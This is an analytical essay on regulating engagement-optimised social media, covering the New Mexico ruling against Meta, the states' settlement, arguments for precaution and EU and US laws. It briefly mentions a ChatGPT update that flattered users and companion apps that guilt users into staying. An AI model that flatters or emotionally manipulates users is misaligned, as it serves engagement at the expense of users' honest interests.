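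The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to remedy the harm, including $420 million for treatment. Only the jury's $375 million penalty punishes past conduct, as Zweifel-Keegan explains, although Huamani and Schuettler called the fund a fine. The penalty and the fund total $942 million. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme, but the judge allowed five years, excluded the cost of new clinics and reduced the sum further because other companies shared the blame.

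For users under 18 in New Mexico, Meta must also:

- stop most push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours;
- hide counts of likes, unless a parent agrees to show them;
- limit use to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram;
- prevent romantic or sexual conversations with its chatbots.

Ninety hours a month is about three hours a day, so the limit affects only heavy users. The most active 1% of the state's teenagers on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day on the site, or 145 hours a month. Since the limit is monthly, a teenager could still spend six hours a day on Instagram for half the month.

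The judge accepted that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations help make the product "irresistibly compelling" for many people, but he did not restrict any of them. One reason was that Meta's competitors use the same features and were not in court, so an order against Meta alone could damage its business unreasonably. He thought limits on features common to the industry should come from legislatures or government agencies.

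The judge also thought that orders to change autoplay, scrolling and ranking might violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, or both, because these features affect how people see other users' posts. The First Amendment restricts the power of the government, including the courts, to interfere with speech. Section 230 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. He felt able to restrict notifications and like counts because they have less to do with the content of posts.

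Biedscheid also objected that the state's requests about the ranking algorithms were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist whose account of engagement ranking appeared earlier, had testified for the state that Meta could ask users more often what they truly value, or measure value over the long run. Those are good suggestions for an engineer, but a court order has to be specific enough for a judge to tell whether the company has obeyed it. For similar reasons, Biedscheid refused to appoint a monitor who would both choose what to measure and decide what level was acceptable.

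The judge did, however, bar Meta from recommending New Mexico teenagers' accounts to adults who have no connection with them. He had found that such recommendations did more than anything else to enable the sexual exploitation of children on the platforms. This rule is easy to check and doesn't change how Meta displays posts. His refusal to regulate algorithms therefore applied to the ranking of content.

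The order may not take effect for some time, because Meta said it would appeal and the five-year period pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* notes that the judge left the ranking system out of the order on jurisdictional and constitutional grounds, but agreed with the state that these features contribute to problematic use.

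### Does blaming design penalise speech?

The New Mexico Department of Justice has said that it sued Meta over the design of its products, rather than as a publisher, to avoid Section 230. The jurors in K.G.M.'s case were likewise told not to hold the companies responsible for the content she saw.

Critics call this distinction a trick. Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) argues that none of the complaints about design would matter without the content, since infinite scroll would not keep anyone awake if the pages were blank. On this view, the lawsuits are really attacks on speech. If companies have to pay whenever young people find their feeds too compelling, they may remove lawful material or shut teenagers out. A gay teenager in a small town could then lose an online community that she can't replace at school. Biedscheid himself accepted that social media helps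 people in marginalised groups find support that may not exist near them.

A rule about design isn't necessarily a rule about speech, even though design and content work together. A ban on notifications at 2 a.m. applies equally to a friend's holiday photos and a politician's video, and the user can still see both in the morning. The objection that design rules restrict speech is much stronger against limits on ranking, because the purpose of ranking is to choose which posts people see. If a legislature banned ranking by predicted comments, some speakers would lose their audience even if the law mentioned no topic.

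Biedscheid's order roughly follows this line. Partly for that reason, Pixel Envy's *Judge Orders Meta to Create $567M Abatement Fund for Child Harms* suggests that people who had feared for Section 230 might be pleased with it. But his position is awkward. He held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from liability because the case was about design, then declined to change the design because that would affect content. Meta can therefore be liable for features that the court believes it cannot safely restrict.

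Other courts have not settled the matter. PPC Land reports that the highest court in Massachusetts ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 does not block such claims, and that on 5 August a federal judge in California found that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech. A 2024 federal appeals court ruling that Biedscheid relied on treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression. TikTok therefore lost the protection of Section 230, which covers only other people's content, but the ruling also gives platforms a reason to claim First Amendment protection instead.

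### The settlement with the states

A much larger group of states had sued Meta in federal court over deception, harmful design and the collection of young children's data. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Meta's request to rule in its favour without a trial, because important facts were in dispute. Her decision meant only that the states had enough evidence to go to trial. On 26 August, PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported that Meta had agreed to pay to end the trial.

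Reports of the total differ because they count different agreements. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* gives up to $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion for Texas, which settled separately. That makes roughly $18 billion. Part of the $17.1 billion depends on what happens with TikTok and YouTube. The full amount is about 24 days of Meta's revenue at its July to September 2026 rate.

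| | New Mexico order | Settlement with 47 states |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day by default |
| Night | No notifications, 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | No access, midnight to 6 a.m., and fewer notifications |
| Feed | No change to ranking | Option of a non-profiled feed |
| Outside checks | No monitor; Meta reports to the court | Independent auditor |
| Duration | Five years | Ten years for most terms |
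| Responsibility | A judge found Meta liable | Meta admits no wrongdoing |

The states obtained by agreement the terms on ranking and outside checks that New Mexico's judge had refused or felt unable to order. A company can consent to terms that a court might not be able to impose, and the requirement to offer a non-profiled feed is specific enough for an auditor to verify. The auditor will have access to Meta's data, systems and staff, and will report to a committee of state attorneys general, which must publish summaries. The agreement does not establish how much such limits change behaviour.

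The settlement adds no finding about harm. Meta may have paid because it expected to lose, because a trial would have exposed more documents, or because investors dislike uncertainty. The states also gave up the chance of a verdict that might have gone further. The agreement still needed Gonzalez Rogers's approval when the parties announced it. It does not end the claims that individuals, schools and school districts have brought themselves, so other juries may hear the same evidence and reach different conclusions.

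## Arguments for restraint before the consequences are understood

Courts and state governments acted against Meta after hundreds of millions of people were already using its products. Many critics think companies and governments should have shown restraint much earlier, by limiting or delaying practices whose effects were still uncertain. They make five main arguments.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
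|---|---|---|
| Timing | A product is easiest to change before many people depend on it. Its harms usually become clear only later. | Set limits early, before the harms are clear. |
| Precaution | Using profiles to raise engagement may do serious harm. Affordable safeguards exist. | Adopt the safeguards without waiting for proof. |
| Consent | Nobody should run risky experiments on people who haven't agreed to them. Companies test products on users who haven't. | Get consent for risky tests or stop running them. |
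| Autonomy | Exploiting a known weakness wrongs a person even if it does no measurable injury. Some profile-based systems do this. | Stop using those systems, whatever studies of health find. |
| Unequal knowledge | Companies hold data that outsiders need to detect harm. Nobody should gain by withholding evidence. | Where a company withholds evidence, count the doubt against it. |

The arguments from consent and autonomy could succeed even if social media turned out to have no effect on mental health, while those from timing and precaution can succeed only if there is a real chance of harm.

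### Changing a product while it is still easy

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described a dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet understands its effects well enough to know what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive.

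Engagement ranking fits this description. In the New Mexico case, Judge Biedscheid accepted that recommendations help make Meta's products hard to resist, but he did not restrict them, partly because restricting only Meta could damage its business. That obstacle would have been much smaller before Meta earned tens of billions of dollars a quarter from its feeds.

Early restraint can target the wrong feature. Facebook had no ranked feed when it reached American colleges in 2004, so a cautious legislator might have restricted messages from strangers without considering ranking.

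Software is also unusually easy to change. X altered its ranking weights between August and November 2026, and OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of ChatGPT within days. But advertising income, creators' livelihoods and users' habits are much harder to change than the code. The timing argument is therefore a stronger reason to keep a product easy to change than to keep it off the market. For example, a company could offer a feed that doesn't use profiling from the start, or a legislature could permit a practice for three years and then require companies to apply for renewal.

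The argument is strongest for practices that are still new. OpenAI announced its test of adverts in ChatGPT only in January 2026. Limiting how it uses people's confidences to choose adverts would cost the company far less now than after ten years of relying on the income.

### Weak and strong precaution

Governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle in 1992. The *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. This form of the principle doesn't require anyone to act on every suspicion.

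Environmentalists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, went further in 1998, declaring that whoever proposes a risky activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. By that standard, a company would have to show that autoplay is safe before switching it on.

In May 2023, Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, issued *Social Media and Youth Mental Health*, a public warning without legal force. It stated that there was not yet enough evidence to tell whether social media was "sufficiently safe" for children. Murthy called for a "safety-first approach", in which protections stay in place until rigorous evidence and independent evaluation demonstrate safety, and gave toys, cars and medicines as examples of products treated this way.

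American law treats those three products differently. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Carmakers may sell cars that still kill people if the cars have seat belts and airbags and pass crash tests. Most of Murthy's recommendations resemble the rules for cars. He wanted safety standards suited to children's ages, the safest settings by default, and limits on features designed to maximise time, attention and engagement. The last recommendation is specifically about optimisation, but most of the evidence behind the advisory was about social media in general. A regulator would also need a test for feeds equivalent to the crash test, and nobody has agreed on one yet.

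Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski contrast Murthy's advisory with a later report from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The Academies found that research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, and they cautioned against measures aimed at the whole population. Murthy and the Academies disagreed mainly about what to do until there is better evidence. Both could be right about the existing evidence, because research that is too weak to show harm may also be too weak to show safety.

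Some advocates of precaution want the restrictions to be provisional. Stankov, Tefera and colleagues (2025), in *A precautionary approach to social media*, argue that the dispute over correlation and causation should not delay protection for young people. They also want governments to watch for harm to isolated, disabled and minority teenagers, and to reconsider blanket bans if research finds no causal link. A government that followed this advice would have to decide in advance what evidence would lead it to change the restrictions.

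### Risks on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that strong precaution "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries risks, including doing nothing.

A rule against creating any risk of serious harm can forbid both using a model and shelving it. Suppose a platform builds a model that uses what people watch to identify those who may be suicidal. If the platform uses the model to offer them a helpline, it risks false alarms and leaks of very sensitive data, and it may later be tempted to use the predictions for advertising. If it shelves the model, someone who needed help may not get it.

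Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, fear dangers that come easily to mind, and neglect the side effects of regulation. For example, a newspaper is probably more likely to cover a girl whose feed worsened her eating disorder than one who recovered with help from an online support group.

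Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle has little force against the weak form in the Rio Declaration, which already takes cost-effectiveness into account. He accepts that regulators can act without being certain of harm, and that even a low risk may justify action. *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein, 2005) recommends balancing costs against benefits instead. Regulators rarely have good figures for either when a product is new, but rough estimates can still show which uncertainties matter most.

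People can reject strong precaution without approving of social media. Sunstein (2026) concludes in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* that many people use it because others do, and that many would be better off if use somehow fell.

### When launching is a bad bet

Imagine that a company has built a feature that predicts when each user is about to leave and shows her something harder to resist. The feature brings a benefit of 10, in some common unit of welfare, but has a 30% chance of doing harm of 100. The expected result of launching it is:

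10 − 0.3 × 100 = −20

Now suppose the company would detect the harm early and reverse it, so that the harm never exceeded 20:

10 − 0.3 × 20 = +4

The feature and its chance of being harmful are the same in both cases, so whether to wait depends on how soon someone would notice the harm and how much of it they could undo.

The +4 is optimistic because it assumes that detection never fails. If monitoring catches the harm with probability d, and the harm is 100 whenever monitoring misses it, the expected result is −20 + 24d. Launching is then worthwhile only if monitoring works more than five times in six. OpenAI's automated tests missed the flattery in its April 2025 update because none of them measured it. A company that measures only engagement may likewise have almost no chance of noticing lost sleep. Some harm is also permanent, such as a teenager's lost year of schooling, and can't be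 undone by quickly switching off the feature.

The example also shows that how much proof critics should need depends on whether early reversal can limit the harm. The psychologist Haidt, in *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, accuses sceptics of demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. He thinks parents and legislators should ask only whether harm is more likely than not, as civil courts do. Even that standard can be too strict. In the example, launching without monitoring is a bad bet whenever the chance of harm exceeds 10%, so a 30% chance is enough to argue against it, though it falls well short of "more likely than not". If early reversal caps the harm at 20, the threshold rises to 50%.

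Restraint can take several forms, with very different results in this example.

| Policy | What happens to the feature | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | It never launches. | 0 |
| Delay without research | It launches a year later with the same risks. | About −20 |
| Staged release with monitoring | 1% of users get it for a year, and everyone else gets it only if it proves harmless. | About +6.2 |
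| Burden of proof on the company, when nobody can tell whether it is safe | It stays off. | 0 |

For staged release, the table assumes that the year-long trial gives the right answer. There is a 30% chance that the feature is harmful, in which case only 1% of users suffer and the harm is 0.2. If it is harmless, the other users lose a year's benefit, say 1 out of 10, which leaves 9. The expected value is 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 0.2, or about 6.2.

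A small trial can miss harm that takes years to develop, or that appears only when all of someone's friends have the feature. Delay is useful only if someone does research in the meantime. Moving the burden of proof to the company matters most when the evidence stays unclear, but it can be a mistake. If the chance of harm were 5% instead of 30%, launching would be worth +5, and a company that couldn't prove safety would have to forgo that benefit.

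### Experiments without consent

Staged release is an experiment on users, so anyone who proposes it has to answer the argument from consent. Meyer (2023), in *‘Take action and protect our kids’*, quotes Murthy's complaint that children "have become unknowing participants in a decades-long experiment". Companies' A/B tests are experiments in the strict sense, but the spread of social media was not, since nobody set up a comparison group.

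University researchers normally need an ethics board's approval to experiment on people. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) found that journals routinely waive this requirement for industry, including for experiments on people's emotions, votes and feeds. One study of Twitter's algorithm involved millions of users without their consent or payment. Universities could not ethically repeat such experiments, so independent researchers cannot check the results.

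Defenders of testing reply that a company that gives everyone an untested feature exposes far more people to risk than one that tries it on a few. If companies needed consent only for tests, they would have a reason to launch features without testing them. This is a good objection to the view that measuring a feature's effects is what makes a test wrong, because the ethical problem is the risk a company imposes on people, whether or not it records the results.

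No one could give meaningful consent to thousands of tests a year, most of them about things like the colour of a button. It would make more sense to seek consent only for tests that could plausibly affect sleep, mood or spending, and to require independent review when those tests involve children. Asking for volunteers would make the results less representative, because people who use an app compulsively may be less willing to join, but this is worth accepting when the possible harm is serious.

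Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to require independent ethical approval before publishing research on people. A company could avoid this rule by not publishing, so ethics reviewers would also need some authority over companies' unpublished tests.

### Wrongs without a measured injury

Suppose a door-to-door salesman learns that a widower can't refuse anyone who mentions his late wife, so he mentions her on every visit and sells the widower a brush each time. The salesman wrongs the widower by using his grief to make sales, even if the widower can afford the brushes and would score no higher on a depression questionnaire.

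A reader of the newsletter technosapiens quoted its line that harm to mental health need not be the threshold for calling something wrong. If a product is wrong for another reason, its maker can't defend it with a trial that finds no effect on mental health. Companion apps that respond to a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty are a plausible example. The extra minute or so of chat probably harms almost no one, but the app gets it by playing on the user's reluctance to hurt someone's feelings.

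The weaker premise is that a particular system exploits a weakness. Recommending rain sounds to someone who can't sleep may help her, while selling her a useless remedy at one in the morning takes advantage of her. Critics therefore have to show that each practice is exploitative, and can't condemn all profiling at once.

The autonomy argument also doesn't settle how far the law should go. Legislators don't punish every discourtesy, and officials who decide which of people's desires are weaknesses may override choices those people endorse. The argument gives companies a strong reason to stop exploiting people now. As a case for legal penalties, it is strongest in blatant cases, such as sending bonuses to gamblers who have asked a company to block them.

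### When the company holds the evidence

Courts sometimes let jurors assume that evidence a party destroyed would have hurt its case. The argument from unequal knowledge applies similar reasoning to research.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues list several ways technology companies control what outsiders learn. The companies' scientists sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish. Former and current Meta employees have alleged that company lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children who used its virtual reality products. Meta said any deletion of such data was to protect children's privacy.

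Companies can also choose what data to share. In one project, Meta is giving four outside teams data about teenage users but won't let them request the content those teenagers saw. Meta's own research found that "eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image issues saw in their feeds, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. This doesn't show that the feed caused the body image issues, since those teenagers may have sought out such content. But without data on what teenagers saw, the outside teams can't look for the pattern or investigate its cause.

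Even published research can favour a company through its choice of standards. A Meta study of benefits to well-being counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 10% of the time. The election experiments that Meta ran with academics used a stricter test. People who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump, and the probability of such a result by chance was 1.5%, or 7.6% after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. They treated the result as not significant, although it would have passed the test used in the well-being study. The correction was good practice, but the test for benefits was too lenient.

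One weakness of the argument is its assumption that companies' data would settle the matter. Viewing records alone can't show how people would have felt with a different feed. Companies may also have honest reasons for secrecy. Many platforms cut researchers' access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which outsiders misused people's data.

Privacy doesn't explain every refusal to share data. X told some researchers to delete all the data they held or pay $42,000 a month, and users gain no privacy if the researchers pay. A fair rule would count missing evidence against a company only if the company had refused a safe way to share it, such as letting approved researchers work inside its systems. Even then, secrecy would justify suspicion but wouldn't prove harm. Meta's unpublished Project Mercury, for example, added little to what others had found.

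### Acting on less evidence

In 2017, 14-year-old Molly Russell died by suicide in London. The coroner's inquest attributed her death to "depression and the negative effects of online content". *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) contrasts this finding with scientists' continuing debate about whether and how digital technologies do harm.

According to the University of Cambridge, Orben and Matias describe a cycle that prolongs the debate. Companies spend too little on safety research and leave the work to independent scientists who lack money and data, so good causal evidence arrives late or never. Without that evidence, governments struggle to regulate and companies have little reason to fund more research. The products also change every week, so a finding can be out of date before anyone publishes it.

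Faster journals would only partly solve this. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined comparative research on language models and found that much of the gap between evaluations of older and newer models already existed when journals received the papers.

Orben and Matias propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower threshold for starting to test remedies. Panels of experts, affected people or members of the public would set the threshold, and they would lower it for a company that obstructed independent research and hid its own safety tests. Meeting it would not trigger a ban. Researchers might test a feed without autoplay on some users while other researchers were still studying whether autoplay does harm. The results would help to show both whether autoplay does harm and whether removing it works as a remedy.

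They also want registries where people can report harm, as drivers report faults in cars. Matias argues in Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* that scientists alienate people who have urgent problems by asking them to wait for more evidence.

Reports alone can't show that a product causes harm. If an app has 200 million users and one in 10,000 develops a certain problem each month for unrelated reasons, that is 20,000 people a month. If 5% of them blame the app and report it, a registry will receive 1,000 reports a month about a harmless product. A jump to 4,000 just after an update would still be a good reason to investigate.

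Other researchers put more emphasis on getting the evidence right. *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025), published shortly before Orben and Matias's paper, argues that the best way to build an accurate evidence base is to fix the recurring flaws in existing research. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski warn that policies based on overstated evidence can do unintended harm and reduce public trust in scientists.

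These warnings are a strong argument against permanent restrictions based on thin evidence, but a much weaker one against temporary tests of remedies. Holly Bear, a psychiatric researcher at Oxford, took a similar view of age limits in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to speculation of a ban on social media for under-16s* (2026). She thought a blanket ban went further than the evidence supports, but wanted any such policy to allow testing as it rolls out. A government could do this by introducing the limit in randomly chosen regions first.

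### Is restraint cheap?

Haidt compares the choice to Pascal's wager, the argument that a person who believes in God loses little if God doesn't exist and gains everything if he does. Haidt writes that the drawbacks of restricting social media will be "minimal and reversible" if the alarm proves false, but that many more children will suffer if it proves true and people do nothing. He suggested measures including phone-free schools, no smartphones before high school, and a minimum age of 16 that social media platforms would have to enforce.

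Schools can easily reverse a phone ban. An enforced age limit has greater drawbacks, because adults may have to prove their age too. The computer scientist Alan Woodward warned in the same collection of reactions that this has consequences for everyone's privacy. An age limit would also shut teenagers out of what the digital rights group EFF calls essential spaces for exploring identity and taking part in civic life, which matter most to marginalised teenagers. Limiting notifications at night would take far less from teenagers than banning their accounts.

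Past alarms give another reason to hesitate before imposing restraint. In 1954 a US Senate subcommittee held hearings on whether comic books caused juvenile delinquency, and the industry responded with a strict code of self-censorship. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski cite an analysis which found that professional bodies' older statements on media often overstated causal claims and cited research selectively. Defenders of restraint can reply that comic books were not tailored to each reader's weaknesses, and that governments reacted too slowly to asbestos. Past cases include both false alarms and late responses, so they can't establish which kind this one is.

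Restraint could also remove things that users and small firms value. Suppose a potter makes mugs for left-handed people, and advertising to 100,000 people at random costs her £500. If 10,000 of them are left-handed and one in 1,000 of those buys a mug, she sells ten and earns £200 before paying for the adverts, so she loses £300. If she can reach only the 10,000 left-handed people, even at twice the price per person, the adverts cost £100 and she makes £100. A ban on all profiling would end her campaign, but a ban on using people's moods or compulsions wouldn't affect it, because she only needs to know which hand they use.

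Odgers, the developmental psychologist who criticised Haidt's book, worries most about what societies neglect while they argue about phones. Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam* reports a 2026 talk in which she pointed out that overdose deaths among American parents more than doubled between 2011 and 2021. She said that caregivers' mental health is among the strongest predictors of how children fare. She would rather hire school counsellors and build drop-in centres than ban social media, and she thinks bans let platforms "off the hook". In the Science Media Centre's *expert comments on evidence on benefits and harms of social media*, Margarita Panayiotou of the University of Manchester also warns that bans may shift responsibility away from the companies that profit.

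Platformer's writer was disappointed that Odgers said so little about direct harms in which platforms are complicit. Odgers's point about money is strongest against measures that are expensive to enforce, such as age checks. A rule against sending teenagers notifications at night would take very little public money away from counsellors. Odgers herself proposes taxing the platforms to pay for the counsellors.

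## What legal and design limits change

Laws and design changes can limit engagement optimisation at four points: the profile a company builds, the ranking that uses it, the interface, and access to the product. Several of the best-known limits are still proposals.

| Limit | Main effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Restricts profiled adverts and requires an optional non-profiled feed | Law |
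| EU AI Act | Bans some harmful manipulation by AI | Law |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Would require off switches for addictive features | Proposal |
| EU KIDS Act | Would restrict children's accounts and the design of services they use | Proposal |
| California's SB 976 | Restricts personalised feeds for minors | Law, under challenge in court |
| Australia's age limit | Bars under-16s from having accounts | Law |

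### Limits on profiles

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling to users they know to be minors. For users of any age, it bans adverts based on profiling with sensitive data, such as data about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation.

These bans work best against explicit profiles. A platform that lets advertisers pick "people with insomnia" from a list is plainly using health data. In the earlier example of the useless sleep remedy, the system learned from viewing records who would finish the advert, without anyone picking insomniacs. The EU's Court of Justice has held that data can be sensitive even if they reveal such facts only indirectly, but a regulator would still have to show that a number in the model reveals insomnia. Loneliness isn't on the list of sensitive data.

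The law firm Osborne Clarke's guide *Digital Regulation* points to two clauses of the AI Act on manipulation. One prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The other prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

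The clause on vulnerabilities covers a system's effect as well as its objective, so a company can't avoid it just by using a model to find the weakness. But software that used a widower's grief to sell him brushes he could afford would probably be legal under this clause, because grief isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities and the harm would be small.

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 12 would extend the existing advert bans to traders that aren't online platforms. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment also included a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 omits it. Another article would ban personalised prices that are likely to harm minors or vulnerable people, but only if the trader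 knew "with reasonable certainty" that the customer belonged to one of these groups. Traders would not have to collect more data to find out.

The omission matters for someone like the gambler who receives a free bet while chasing his losses. Article 12 would probably not protect him, because he is an adult and a betting record isn't obviously sensitive data. He might have a better case under the proposal's general ban on unfair practices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal recognises vulnerability caused by personal circumstances as well as by age or disability. A regulator would still have to argue that his circumstances were grave enough to impair his judgement.

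The European Parliament and the member governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal. If they pass it as drafted, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force, and the Commission will be able to fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

### Limits on ranking

Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't use profiling. That version helps people who look for it, but most people stay with the default, as in the 2023 experiment on X.

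A feed can also pursue engagement without profiling users. For example, a platform could show everyone the posts that attract the most comments overall. In *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*, members of the European Parliament call for a ban on engagement-based recommendation algorithms for minors and, separately, for an end to recommendations based on profiling them. These requests to the Commission have no legal force.

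*A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the contested parts of California's SB 976. The law bars platforms from giving minors a feed personalised from their past behaviour unless a parent verifiably consents. It also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day and requires companies to assess by 2027 whether each user is a minor.

Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block these rules, arguing that choosing what to show a teenager is a form of speech. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026. He accepted that moderating content can be expressive, since a company that bars posts about self-harm is making a value judgement. But he thought that a personalised feed expresses nothing and is "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. For example, a platform shows someone cat videos because a model predicts she will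 watch them, and the company doesn't need to have any opinion about cats.

The comparison with a mirror is only partly convincing. A feed responds to what a user has watched, but the company decides how much each reaction counts. When Facebook made a long comment worth 30 likes, it was judging what kind of posts people should see. In 2024, before Davila's ruling, a federal appeals court also treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression. Davila ruled only that the companies were unlikely to win, so he or a higher court could still decide otherwise.

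### Limits on the interface

The European Commission's case against TikTok is a major European test of rules on addictive design. In February 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act by not properly assessing or sufficiently reducing the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommender system. It considered TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss and said its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system.

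TikTok called this a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. ByteDance reportedly hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

The Commission has since issued more preliminary findings but has not announced a final decision on addictive design. In July it criticised TikTok's protection of minors. In November it objected to "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image to people who have interacted with similar ones (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). TikTok rejected these findings as "fundamentally inaccurate"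 (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). They were the fifth set of preliminary findings against the company, which had so far faced no far-reaching consequences, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026).

TikTok's risk report for 2025 shows how hard it is to tell whether a safeguard works. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that TikTok uses "dispersion" models to avoid showing too many similar videos in a row on themes that may be harmful in large amounts. TikTok doesn't state in the report how much repetition it allows. It rated the remaining risk as medium partly because of how many rule-breaking videos it had removed, but dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals doesn't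 show whether dispersion works. Isola also found that TikTok measured its tools for users by how many people adopted them instead of by their effects.

The Digital Fairness Act would set a rule for all traders, so the Commission would not have to build a case against each platform. Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks (rewards for using a product every day) and certain interactions with AI. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, which create legal duties.

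The American technology think tank ITIF (2026) objects that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder and that the Commission cites no clinical evidence that these features cause it. It adds that a definition based on "excessive" use could cover any engaging book or television programme. ITIF is right about the diagnosis, but a law can deal with compulsive use without calling it a disease. A book or television programme also can't adapt when someone starts to lose interest, as a personalised feed can. The word "excessive" is a more serious problem, because companies can't tell from it how much use is too much. Regulators could instead test whether people use a product less, and are glad to, when given an easy way to stop.

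Article 17 would mostly require companies to provide an off switch. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports that the Commission considered requiring the features to be off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the law. She also wants the final text to make clear that providing a switch is no defence for a manipulative feature.

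In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted addictive features to be off unless users opt in. That figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, so it isn't an estimate of public opinion. A good reason to keep these features off by default is that people who find it hard to stop scrolling are badly placed to search the settings for a way to stop.

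### Limits on access

Age limits restrict use of the whole product. The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that the Act would bar children under 13 from creating social media accounts and set graded restrictions for those under 15. Teenagers could open an account on their own from 15.

News coverage concentrated on that age, but the proposed KIDS Act has more than 40 articles. It would also impose rules on child-friendly design for social networks, video platforms, games, app stores and AI chatbots (Dreyer, *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*). Platforms already have a general duty to keep minors safe. In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of non-binding guidelines explaining that duty (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). They advise platforms to turn off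 autoplay, streaks and push notifications for children by default, and to rely more on what children say they want to see than on how they behave.

France became the first EU country to ban social media for under-15s, with enforcement due to begin in September 2026, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*. The European Parliament has called for a minimum age of 16 across the EU, with access from 13 if parents consent, but this isn't law (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

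Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect on 10 December 2025. In January 2026, the country's eSafety Commissioner announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts. The figure shows that platforms acted on the law, but it doesn't count the children who came back with a false date of birth, borrowed a parent's account or watched videos without logging in, or measure sleep or mental health.

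Researchers could learn more by comparing Australians just under 16 with those just over. The two groups are much alike, except that only the older one may have accounts, so if the younger group slept better, the law would be a likely reason. This comparison would miss any benefit that depends on a whole class leaving together, because 16-year-olds whose friends have lost their accounts have less reason to log in themselves.

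### The sleep reminder that kept people up

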